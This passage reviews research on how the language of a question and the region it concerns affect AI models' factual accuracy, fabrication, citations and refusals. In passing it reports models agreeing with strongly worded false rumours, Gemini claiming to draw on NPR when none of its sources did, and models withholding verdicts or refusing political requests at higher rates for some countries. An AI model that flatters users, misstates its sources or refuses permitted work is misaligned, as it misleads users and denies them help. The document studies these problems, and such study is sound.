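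Afolabi and colleagues conclude that place matters much more than language, because the 30-point gap between countries in English is more than three times the 9-point drop from English to Yorùbá on Nigerian questions. But the models scored only 20% on those questions in English, which limited how far they could drop. On the British and American questions, switching to Yorùbá lowered scores by 22 to 24 points. In relative terms, place still matters more, but by a smaller margin. Changing the country from the United Kingdom to Nigeria removes 59% of the correct answers, and changing the language to Yorùbá removes 44%.

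On Nigerian questions, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Grok 4.6 lost 14% to 35% of their accuracy when asked in Yorùbá instead of English, while Qwen3, Kimi K2.5 and Mistral Large 3 lost 67% to 88%.

Asking in Yorùbá, a Nigerian language, gave no advantage on questions about Nigeria. If asking in Yorùbá lowers the share of correct answers by 44% whatever the country, Nigeria's share should fall from 20.1% to 11.2%, which is what the team measured. This is probably because Nigeria publishes its official statistics in English, so models have little Yorùbá text to learn them from.

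The team also tested questions in the Nigerian languages with answers requested in English, and accuracy changed by less than 2 points in each language. Afolabi and colleagues' results do not show that a model which fails on a Nigerian fact in Yorùbá has never learned it, as they infer, because models answered some of the same questions correctly in English. All eight gave the correct age range of the women in Nigeria's 2024 health survey when asked in English, but only four did in Yorùbá. The other four had apparently learned the fact but could not connect it with the Yorùbá question.

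The balance may differ for other subjects. Afolabi and colleagues note that Afri-MCQA, which tested models on 7,500 questions about everyday African culture, found language to be the main limitation. Models know more about culture than about statistics, so their accuracy can fall further when the language changes. Both conclusions concern accuracy, and neither shows whether models fabricate or refuse more often in African languages.

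### When the local language helps

Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* that asking about a country in its own language can help models answer correctly. They asked 14 open models roughly 800 questions in 13 languages, such as which country a city is in or an artist is from. Several models correctly answered that Rashed Al Shashai is from Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but not when asked in English.

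Llama-3-70B got 2.4% of questions wrong when the language matched the country and 9.9% when it did not. For the much smaller Gemma-2-2B, the rates were 10.0% and 45.8%.

However, every answer was the name of a country, and a question counted as matching when the correct answer was the country associated with its language. A model that answered "Nepal" to every question in Nepali and "Japan" to every question in Japanese would get all the matching questions right and all the others wrong. Some of the advantage could therefore come from guessing. Counting how often the wrong answers named the country associated with the language would show how much.

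The study also contains a clear case of language causing a fabrication about a well-covered country. Llama-3-70B correctly placed Dijon in France when asked in English, but in Hindi it misread the name as "De Janeiro" and placed the city in Brazil.

### Thirty languages and no clear trend

If models fabricate more where training text is scarce, they should fabricate more in languages with little text online. Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) tested this in 30 languages in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* and found no relationship between how much text a language has online and how often models fabricate in it.

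They selected 25,685 articles from the Wikipedias in these languages and had GPT-4 write 51,133 questions that the articles could answer. They then collected long answers from 11 open models with up to 9 billion parameters in the Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Mistral, Aya and EuroLLM families.

This was too much text to check by hand, so the team trained a detector based on Llama 3 8B. Given the Wikipedia article and the model's answer, it labels each token (a word or part of a word) as hallucinated or not. The team trained it on about 30,000 English passages with artificial errors, which they machine-translated into the other languages.

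The detector makes mistakes, so the team measured them on passages into which GPT-4 had inserted errors. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that were really errors, and recall is the share of errors that the detector flagged. The team used both to correct the raw counts:

hallucination rate = (precision × flagged tokens) ÷ (recall × all tokens)

Suppose the detector flags 900 of 10,000 tokens, with a precision of 80% and a recall of 60%. About 720 of the flags are correct. These are 60% of the errors, so the estimated total is 1,200 wrong tokens, or 12% of the text.

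The 11 models' average fabrication rates ranged from 7% to 12%. Sindhi, with 18,000 Wikipedia articles, had the lowest rate, at 5.8%, and Hebrew had the highest, at 16.8%. Across the 30 languages, the rate did not correlate with the number of Wikipedia articles or with the language's share of Common Crawl. This is evidence against the idea that models simply fabricate more in languages with less training data, which would predict higher rates in languages like Sindhi.

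### Longer answers contain more false text

Models wrote longer answers in the languages they handled better, and these answers contained more false text in total. At a hallucination rate of 10%, for example, a 400-token answer contains 40 false tokens and a 150-token answer contains 15. But Obaid ul Islam and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05) between a language's average answer length and its hallucination rate, so the longer answers were not less reliable per token.

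Longer answers are also more likely to contain at least one false claim. If each claim has an independent 10% chance of being false, an answer with 5 claims has a 41% chance of containing an error, and an answer with 20 claims has an 88% chance. A study that counts every answer with an error as a fabrication could therefore find more fabrication in longer English answers than in shorter Sindhi ones, even if individual claims were equally reliable in both languages.

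### Limits of the thirty-language result

The most important limitation is that the topics changed along with the language. Each language's questions came from its own Wikipedia, and a small Wikipedia may contain a larger share of articles on famous subjects, which models can learn about from English text. The Sindhi questions may therefore have been easier than the Hebrew ones. The claims that Qazi and colleagues collected in 47 languages have a similar problem, because a claim's language often depends on where it circulated.

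The correction for detector errors can also hide differences between languages, because precision depends on how common errors are. Suppose a detector catches 80% of false tokens and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. On test passages in which 30% of the tokens are false, its precision is 87%. If researchers apply that figure to answers with fewer errors, they get:

| True rate | Estimated rate |
|---|---|
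| 5% | 9.5% |
| 15% | 17.7% |

With these invented numbers, a threefold difference shrinks to less than twofold. The test passages probably did contain more errors than ordinary answers, because GPT-4 had instructions to insert them.

The team checked its method against human labels in Arabic, Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and the two produced similar estimates, with a correlation of 0.83. But the annotators labelled the same kind of passage, and all five are major languages, so the check can't show how well the method works for Sindhi. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) provides synthetic training data for detectors in 215 languages, but better detectors would not fix the mismatch in topics.

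The rates also include more than fabrication, since nearly a third of the passages the annotators marked were unverifiable or subjective rather than false. All 11 models were small, so larger commercial models could show a different pattern.

### The same people in 19 languages

In *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) asked six models from the Llama 3, Aya 23 and Qwen2 families for biographies of the same 485 people in 19 languages. A separate model split each biography into single facts and checked whether Wikipedia supported them. The table shows the results for prompts written in each language, with the answers translated into English and compared with English Wikipedia. The last column is a rough estimate based on the two before it.

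| Language group | Supported facts | Facts per biography | Unsupported facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 71.8% | 82 | 23 |
| High-resource (such as Spanish) | 69.3% | 73 | 22 |
| Medium-resource (such as Hindi) | 61.3% | 59 | 23 |
| Low-resource (such as Swahili) | 47.6% | 34 | 18 |

The share of unsupported facts nearly doubles from English to the low-resource languages, but the number of these facts falls because the biographies are much shorter. As in the thirty-language study, the major languages have at least as much false text per answer, but here the rate rises as languages become less common online.

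The two studies used some of the same model families, so the choice of models doesn't obviously explain their disagreement. The difference in topics seems more likely to matter, since only Chataigner and colleagues asked about the same subjects in every language. Their study is therefore the better test of the effect of language.

However, some of their gap comes from the scoring. The method penalises biographies with fewer than ten facts, so one with five correct facts and no errors scores below 40%. An unsupported fact may also be true but missing from the Wikipedia summary. Even when the team checked English Wikipedia against itself, the score was usually between 90% and 100%.

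When the team wrote the prompts in English but still asked for biographies in the low-resource languages, the score rose from 47.6% to 56.9%. In NaijaFacts, changing only the language of the answer made almost no difference. These results suggest that models have trouble both understanding questions and writing answers in low-resource languages.

The 485 people each had a Wikipedia page in all 19 languages, and Americans were the largest group. The study therefore shows that language can affect answers about internationally famous people, but it doesn't show how language affects answers about a town in Tamil Nadu or a Kenyan judge.

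### Burmese, Armenian and climate science

Studies of low-resource languages can't show a gap between languages unless they also test a major one. Trivedi, Shaikh and Sharma (2026), in *So, How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate on Low-Resource Languages?*, asked models 99 questions about mpox in Burmese and 50 more general ones in Armenian. Software compared each answer with a reference answer and counted contradictions as hallucinations. The rates were 5% to 19% in Burmese and, when models had no supporting text, 32% to 56% in Armenian. They didn't test an English version for comparison.

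The prompt alone could explain much of the range in Burmese, where Llama 3.1 8B's rate fell from 19.2% to 6.2% when the prompt included examples with step-by-step reasoning. The software that labeled the answers was also unreliable. In the Armenian test without supporting text, it marked 16 of the larger Llama model's answers as contradictions, but human checkers judged 11 of them to be true.

Vague answers lower a model's contradiction rate even if the model can give few accurate details, because they count in the denominator without adding contradictions. SeaLLM, a small model for Southeast Asian languages, had one of the lowest rates in Burmese, at 5.05%, but 40% to 50% of its answers were very generic. The same effect could have lowered the rates for Sindhi and other small languages in the study by Obaid ul Islam and colleagues, which divided by all the text a model wrote.

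Climate science is a better subject for comparing languages, because most of its facts do not depend on where the user lives. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published tests of up to 33 models in 13 languages, using nine climate and environmental datasets (Das, 2026, *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*). Average accuracy was 88.6% in English and similar in Spanish, French and Portuguese, according to allAfrica's *AI Gets Climate Science Right* (2026). It was lower in Hindi and Bengali (83.6%), Urdu (81.4%) and Swahili (78.3%).

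The share of answers that were not correct was nearly twice as high in Swahili (21.7%) as in English (11.4%). This supports the idea that language affects accuracy on climate science, a subject not tied to one region. Accuracy fell by about 10 points, less than half the drop for questions in Yorùbá about British and American statistics, perhaps because climate science is better covered in many languages. These figures don't separate false answers from refusals, so the increase in fabrication could be smaller.

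### North Korea in three languages

North Korea is an unusual case because the outside world has published a great deal about it, much of it false. Cho, Cho and Seo (2025), in *Hermit Kingdom Through the Lens of Multiple Perspectives*, tested five models on seven false rumours and six lesser-known topics, mostly true. One rumour was that Kim Jong Un had his uncle fed to starving dogs. They asked about each topic five times in March 2024 and recorded whether the model accepted the statement, rejected it, left it uncertain or refused to answer. Each cell shows the shares that were correct, refused, and wrong or undecided:

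| Model | English | Chinese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 57 / 5 / 38% | 55 / 0 / 45% | 45 / 12 / 43% |
| Gemini | 46 / 40 / 14% | 31 / 42 / 28% | 40 / 38 / 22% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 75 / 8 / 17% | 57 / 0 / 43% | 72 / 0 / 28% |
| Qwen-72B | not tested | 78 / 0 / 22% | not tested |
| Solar Mini | not tested | not tested | 66 / 2 / 32% |

The three models tested in all three languages were most accurate in English, even though Korean is the country's own language. Gemini was the least accurate of the three in every language, but it also gave the fewest wrong or undecided answers because it refused about 40% of the questions.

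The prompts about rumours were worded more strongly in Chinese and Korean than in English. The English one began with "Apparently", while the Chinese one called the rumour obvious and the Korean one called it a clear fact. Models tend to agree with users, so the stronger wording could have led to more errors in Chinese and Korean.

The questions about lesser-known topics allow a fairer comparison because they all began with the equivalent of "I heard that" in each of the three languages. ChatGPT-3.5 still did best in English, with 83% correct, compared with 67% in Chinese and 50% in Korean. Claude 3 Sonnet scored 83% in both English and Korean, and 67% in Chinese. These results show that the language of the question can change the answer, but six topics are too few to show that one language is generally more reliable.

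In English, ChatGPT-3.5 was right about only 34% of the rumours. Cho and colleagues suggest that the training text contained the false stories far more often than the corrections. If so, more text about a place can make a model more likely to repeat a falsehood. But a model that simply agreed with the user would also do badly on the rumours and well on the lesser-known topics, which were mostly true. The test therefore can't show how much of the difference comes from the training text.

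## Whether access to search closes the gap

Most of the tests described so far made models answer from memory, but many assistants now search the web and give the model what they find. Search can help test what causes the regional gap. If models do worse on poorer countries because they have learned fewer facts about them, giving them documents that contain those facts should shrink the gap. If the gap persists, the available documents may lack the facts, the search may miss the documents that contain them, or the model may misread what it is given.

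A simple example shows how search can also widen a gap. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions about region A and 40% about region B correctly from memory, and never refuses. With search, it finds the answer for a share f of the questions and gets all of these right. For the rest it relies on memory, where its accuracy is m. If the search is equally likely to succeed whether or not the model remembers the fact, then

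accuracy = f + (1 − f) × m

The values below are invented:

| | Accuracy, A | Accuracy, B | Fabricated, A | Fabricated, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 70% | 40% | 30% | 60% |
| Search finds 90% of answers for both regions | 97% | 94% | 3% | 6% |
| Search finds 60% for A and 20% for B | 88% | 52% | 12% | 48% |
| The same, but the model refuses if search fails | 60% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

A source that covers both regions well cuts the accuracy gap from 30 points to 3. A source that mostly covers region A widens it to 36 points, even though accuracy improves for both regions. If the model refuses whenever the search fails, the gap grows to 40 points, but the model fabricates nothing.

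### Search for official statistics

In WorldBench, Moayeri and colleagues tested Cohere's Command model with and without web search. Search reduced its mean error from 0.416 to 0.231. The gap between the income groups with the largest and smallest errors fell from 0.15 to 0.02, about what they would expect if countries were grouped at random.

If search had reduced all errors by the same proportion, the gap would have fallen only to about 0.08. Search therefore helped most with the income groups where the model had done worst, as the memory explanation predicts. Greater accuracy alone doesn't seem to have the same effect. The most accurate model in the study had a mean error of 0.19 without search, yet its income gap was wider than 0.02.

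Search did not close the gap between regions, which was still at least 0.1. Some of this gap could be due to chance, because North America has only three countries.

The result also comes from a single model released in 2023, and its errors remained large. A score of 0.231 corresponds to answering 77 when the true value is 100. The test excluded replies without a usable number, so if the model declined to answer more often for poor countries when its search failed, the gap would look smaller than it was.

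### Search in Wikipedia

Coelho and colleagues gave models two kinds of help with the 600 news claims they had also tested without sources. In one set-up, the model could look up Wikipedia articles and sections, with a limit of 15 steps. In the other, it received the article from which the team had taken the claim. For false claims, this was the fact-check itself, so the model only had to read the answer. Each cell shows accuracy with Wikipedia, then with the original article:

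| Region | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 52% / 100% | 74% / 100% | 93% / 100% |
| Europe | 33% / 99% | 69% / 98% | 87% / 99% |
| Asia-Pacific | 42% / 100% | 46% / 99% | 85% / 100% |
| Latin America | 25% / 97% | 40% / 98% | 82% / 97% |
| Middle East | 26% / 98% | 38% / 99% | 76% / 99% |
| Africa | 19% / 98% | 24% / 98% | 58% / 99% |

The original article almost eliminated the gap between North and South, while Wikipedia left it unchanged or widened it:

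| Accuracy gap, North minus South | Claim only | Wikipedia | Original article |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 19.3 points | 19.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.3 points | 29.0 points | 0.7 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.7 points | 16.3 points | 1.3 points |

The North's relative advantage was 63% with Wikipedia and 1% with the original article, so the study's headline figure of 29.5% averages very different results.

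Access to Wikipedia lowered accuracy because two of the models gave "unclear" verdicts much more often. GPT-4o's rose from 184 to 396, and Claude's from 49 to 285. Both had judged many of these claims correctly without Wikipedia, so they seem to have treated an unsuccessful search as a reason to withhold a verdict. Their wrong verdicts also fell, from 26 to 7 for GPT-4o and from 42 to 24 for Claude.

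GPT-4o and Claude therefore behaved much like the model in the last row of the invented example. Even if all 7 of GPT-4o's wrong verdicts concerned the South, they would explain only 2.3 points of its 19-point gap. For Claude, wrong verdicts could explain at most 8 points of its 29-point gap. Search widened Claude's accuracy gap, but mostly because Claude gave more "unclear" verdicts about the South.

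Llama 3.3 gave only 24 "unclear" verdicts with Wikipedia, and its wrong verdicts fell only from 100 to 95. Its regional totals imply that its rate of wrong verdicts was between 8 and 24 points higher for the South. These results suggest that the effect of search on fabrication depends on whether a model refuses when it finds nothing, although a wrong verdict is not the same as a fabrication.

### Why an encyclopedia helps less than a database

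A search of the World Bank's data can find a figure for Chad in the same place as one for Denmark. Wikipedia's coverage is much less even, and it includes few of the rumours, from any region, that fact-checkers investigate. In one example, GPT-4o had to judge a claim that Vladimir Putin had criticised the lifestyle of "rich Africans". It tried to open two sections of Putin's Wikipedia article that didn't exist, read the one on his public image, and answered "false".

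Uneven Wikipedia coverage is a plausible reason for the wider gap in Claude's results. Compared with the claim-only test, Claude's accuracy fell by 23 points in both Europe and North America but by 41 to 47 points in the other four regions. GPT-4o's accuracy fell most in Europe, by 43 points, so uneven coverage can't explain every model's results.

The two studies also differ in ways unrelated to their sources. WorldBench asked for a number, while Coelho and colleagues let models answer "unclear" and counted that as an error. To isolate the effect of the source, researchers would need to give the same model the same questions with each source in turn.

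Still, the models scored nearly perfectly when given the original articles, which shows that they could process articles about Africa almost as well as articles about Europe. Most of the gap must therefore come from what they retained from training and what they can find. In ordinary use, what they can find depends on which sources the assistant's search returns.

### Sources on African crises

The African Humanitarian AI Citation Index examined 1,083 citations that ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Perplexity gave in answers about humanitarian conditions in ten African countries. According to African Arguments' *When AI Explains African Crises, Local Knowledge Is Barely Visible*, 5.5% came from organisations based in the country concerned. United Nations agencies and other multilateral organisations supplied 68.8%, and the five most-cited organisations supplied 40.3%.

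Local sources were also unevenly distributed. Kenyan organisations accounted for 31 of the 60 local citations. The index found no local source among 100 citations about the Democratic Republic of the Congo, none for Sudan and one for Somalia. Kenya may lead partly because many humanitarian organisations have regional offices in Nairobi.

*When AI Cites Local Sources on African Crises, Who Else Gets Cited?* (Whitehead, 2026) found that assistants seldom relied on local sources alone. Of the 33 answers that cited a local organisation, 28 also cited a United Nations source.

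These figures don't show that the answers were wrong. United Nations agencies report on all ten countries, so for some questions they may cover rich and poor countries alike, much as the World Bank did in WorldBench. Search is more likely to fail on a local event that these agencies didn't report, particularly if local accounts are hard to find.

The index also used only English questions, although French, Portuguese or Arabic is widely used in several of the countries. It didn't measure how many suitable local sources existed, and it counted only verifiable citations, which would leave out any that the assistants had invented. Some platforms gave incomplete information about their sources, but ChatGPT, which provided source details for all 90 questions, showed a similar pattern (7.2% local and 70.9% multilateral). The index had no European country for comparison, so it is unclear whether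 a local share of 5.5% is unusually low.

### News answers in 18 countries

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC ran a much larger audit of answers about the news. For their report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries rated 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found a significant problem of some kind in 45% of the answers and a significant accuracy problem in 20%.

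The results varied widely between the 23 combinations of broadcaster and language:

| Answers with a significant problem | Lowest | Overall | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 26% | 45% | 67% |
| Accuracy | 8% | 20% | 40% |
| Sourcing | 14% | 31% | 51% |

Each combination had only about 120 answers. If the true rate of accuracy problems were 20% everywhere, samples of this size would usually give results between about 13% and 27%, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole range. But different journalists rated each set, and some may have been stricter than others. The EBU report warns that the research was not designed to compare countries or languages.

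The audit also can't show whether assistants know less about some places, because all the broadcasters used the same 30 main questions. Journalists in Georgia and Germany rated answers about the same events, such as American tariffs. The differences could come from the language, the available sources or the raters. Nearly all the broadcasters were in Europe or North America, and none were in Africa or Latin America.

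The results for individual questions give a little more evidence about the effect of place. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had a significant problem, as did 46% of those about why the United States bombed Yemen. But the rates were just as high for whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war (48%) and how he had calculated his tariffs (46%). The report attributes such problems to fast-changing or complicated stories, which fits these results better than a lack of coverage does.

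The EBU summarises the study on its web page as showing that assistants misrepresent news whatever the language or territory. This fairly describes how widespread the problems were, but it does not mean they were equally common everywhere.

The evidence for a difference in sourcing is better. Answers in English were significantly more likely than others to link to their sources. Georgia's public broadcaster reported that most answers relied on English-language summaries, even though the prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's website. A search tool can therefore miss local documents.

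Search also didn't prevent false claims about sources. Gemini introduced one answer as drawing on the American broadcaster NPR, but none of the 11 sources it listed were from NPR. Assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions (0.5%), so any regional difference in accuracy would mostly appear as a difference in false, outdated or vague answers.

### Election questions in Senegal and Ghana

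Audits of election information cover some of the countries that the EBU study left out. In April 2025, AfricTivistes and Democracy Reporting International (2025) tested five chatbots on Senegal's parliamentary election of November 2024. None accounted for recent political developments, and some confidently gave false information.

AfricTivistes' *AI and Elections* reports that ChatGPT-4o and Claude did relatively well, while the smaller ChatGPT-4o mini made frequent errors and Copilot and Gemini often gave incomplete, vague or outdated answers. Vague answers aren't fabrications, so Copilot and Gemini didn't necessarily invent more than the others. The outdated answers could also mean that the chatbots relied on memory instead of search, so the audit may reveal little about how well search works for Senegal.

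In Ghana, Democracy Reporting International's *Bots on Ballots* compared chatbots' answers in several languages. The results in Ewe were consistently poor, and the best chatbot, Claude, scored only 36%. The chatbots also didn't consistently cite sources that users could check. Differences between languages within one country reflect language more than place, so they can't show whether chatbots would do better on elections elsewhere.

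During the U.S. presidential primaries, AI experts and election officials also found that chatbots gave false and misleading information about elections (Burke, 2024, *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*). The errors in Senegal and Ghana could therefore reflect a general weakness with elections. The American and African tests used different questions, chatbots and dates, so comparing their scores wouldn't show whether chatbots are less accurate about the African elections.

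### Refusals about politics

In August 2026, ITWeb Africa's *Bias in AI chatbots triggers African concern* reported warnings that inconsistent answers about politics could erode trust in AI across Africa. Two of the experts it quoted pointed to the small amount of online text about African politics. The study that prompted the story didn't test this explanation or include any African countries.

For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for protest flyers and satirical poems about governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of requests about five countries that punish political criticism (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), compared with 14% for Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. When asked for opinions, they refused at similar rates for both groups.

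The Oversight Board accessed the models directly instead of through chatbots, and it asked them to write criticism, not to state facts. Its findings therefore don't show that assistants give less accurate answers about any country. But they do show that refusals can differ between countries for reasons other than coverage, which matters when measuring fabrication. China, for example, appears in training text far more often than most countries. If models were similarly reluctant to answer factual questions about Chinese politics, they would fabricate less per question on that topic even if they knew no more about it.

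### What a matched audit would need

To show that search leaves a regional gap in fabrication, an audit needs a comparison country and similar questions about both places. Senegal and France would be a useful pair for questions about elections, because researchers could ask about both countries in French. They could test the same assistants five months after a parliamentary election in each country, with search on and off, and count fabrications, refusals and vague answers separately.

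Researchers would also need to save the pages that each search returned. If the correct answer was missing from the pages about Senegal but present in those about France, the problem would be in the sources or the search. If both sets contained the correct answer and the model still gave more false answers about Senegal, the problem would be in how the model used the pages.

Switching search tools can also help separate these causes. Gazzetta's *The engine behind the answer*, a 2026 audit of answers about Iran, tests models with their own providers' search and with a fixed index. It uses 36 questions in Persian and 12 in English. A similar audit covering two countries could show whether a regional gap persists when every model searches the same documents.
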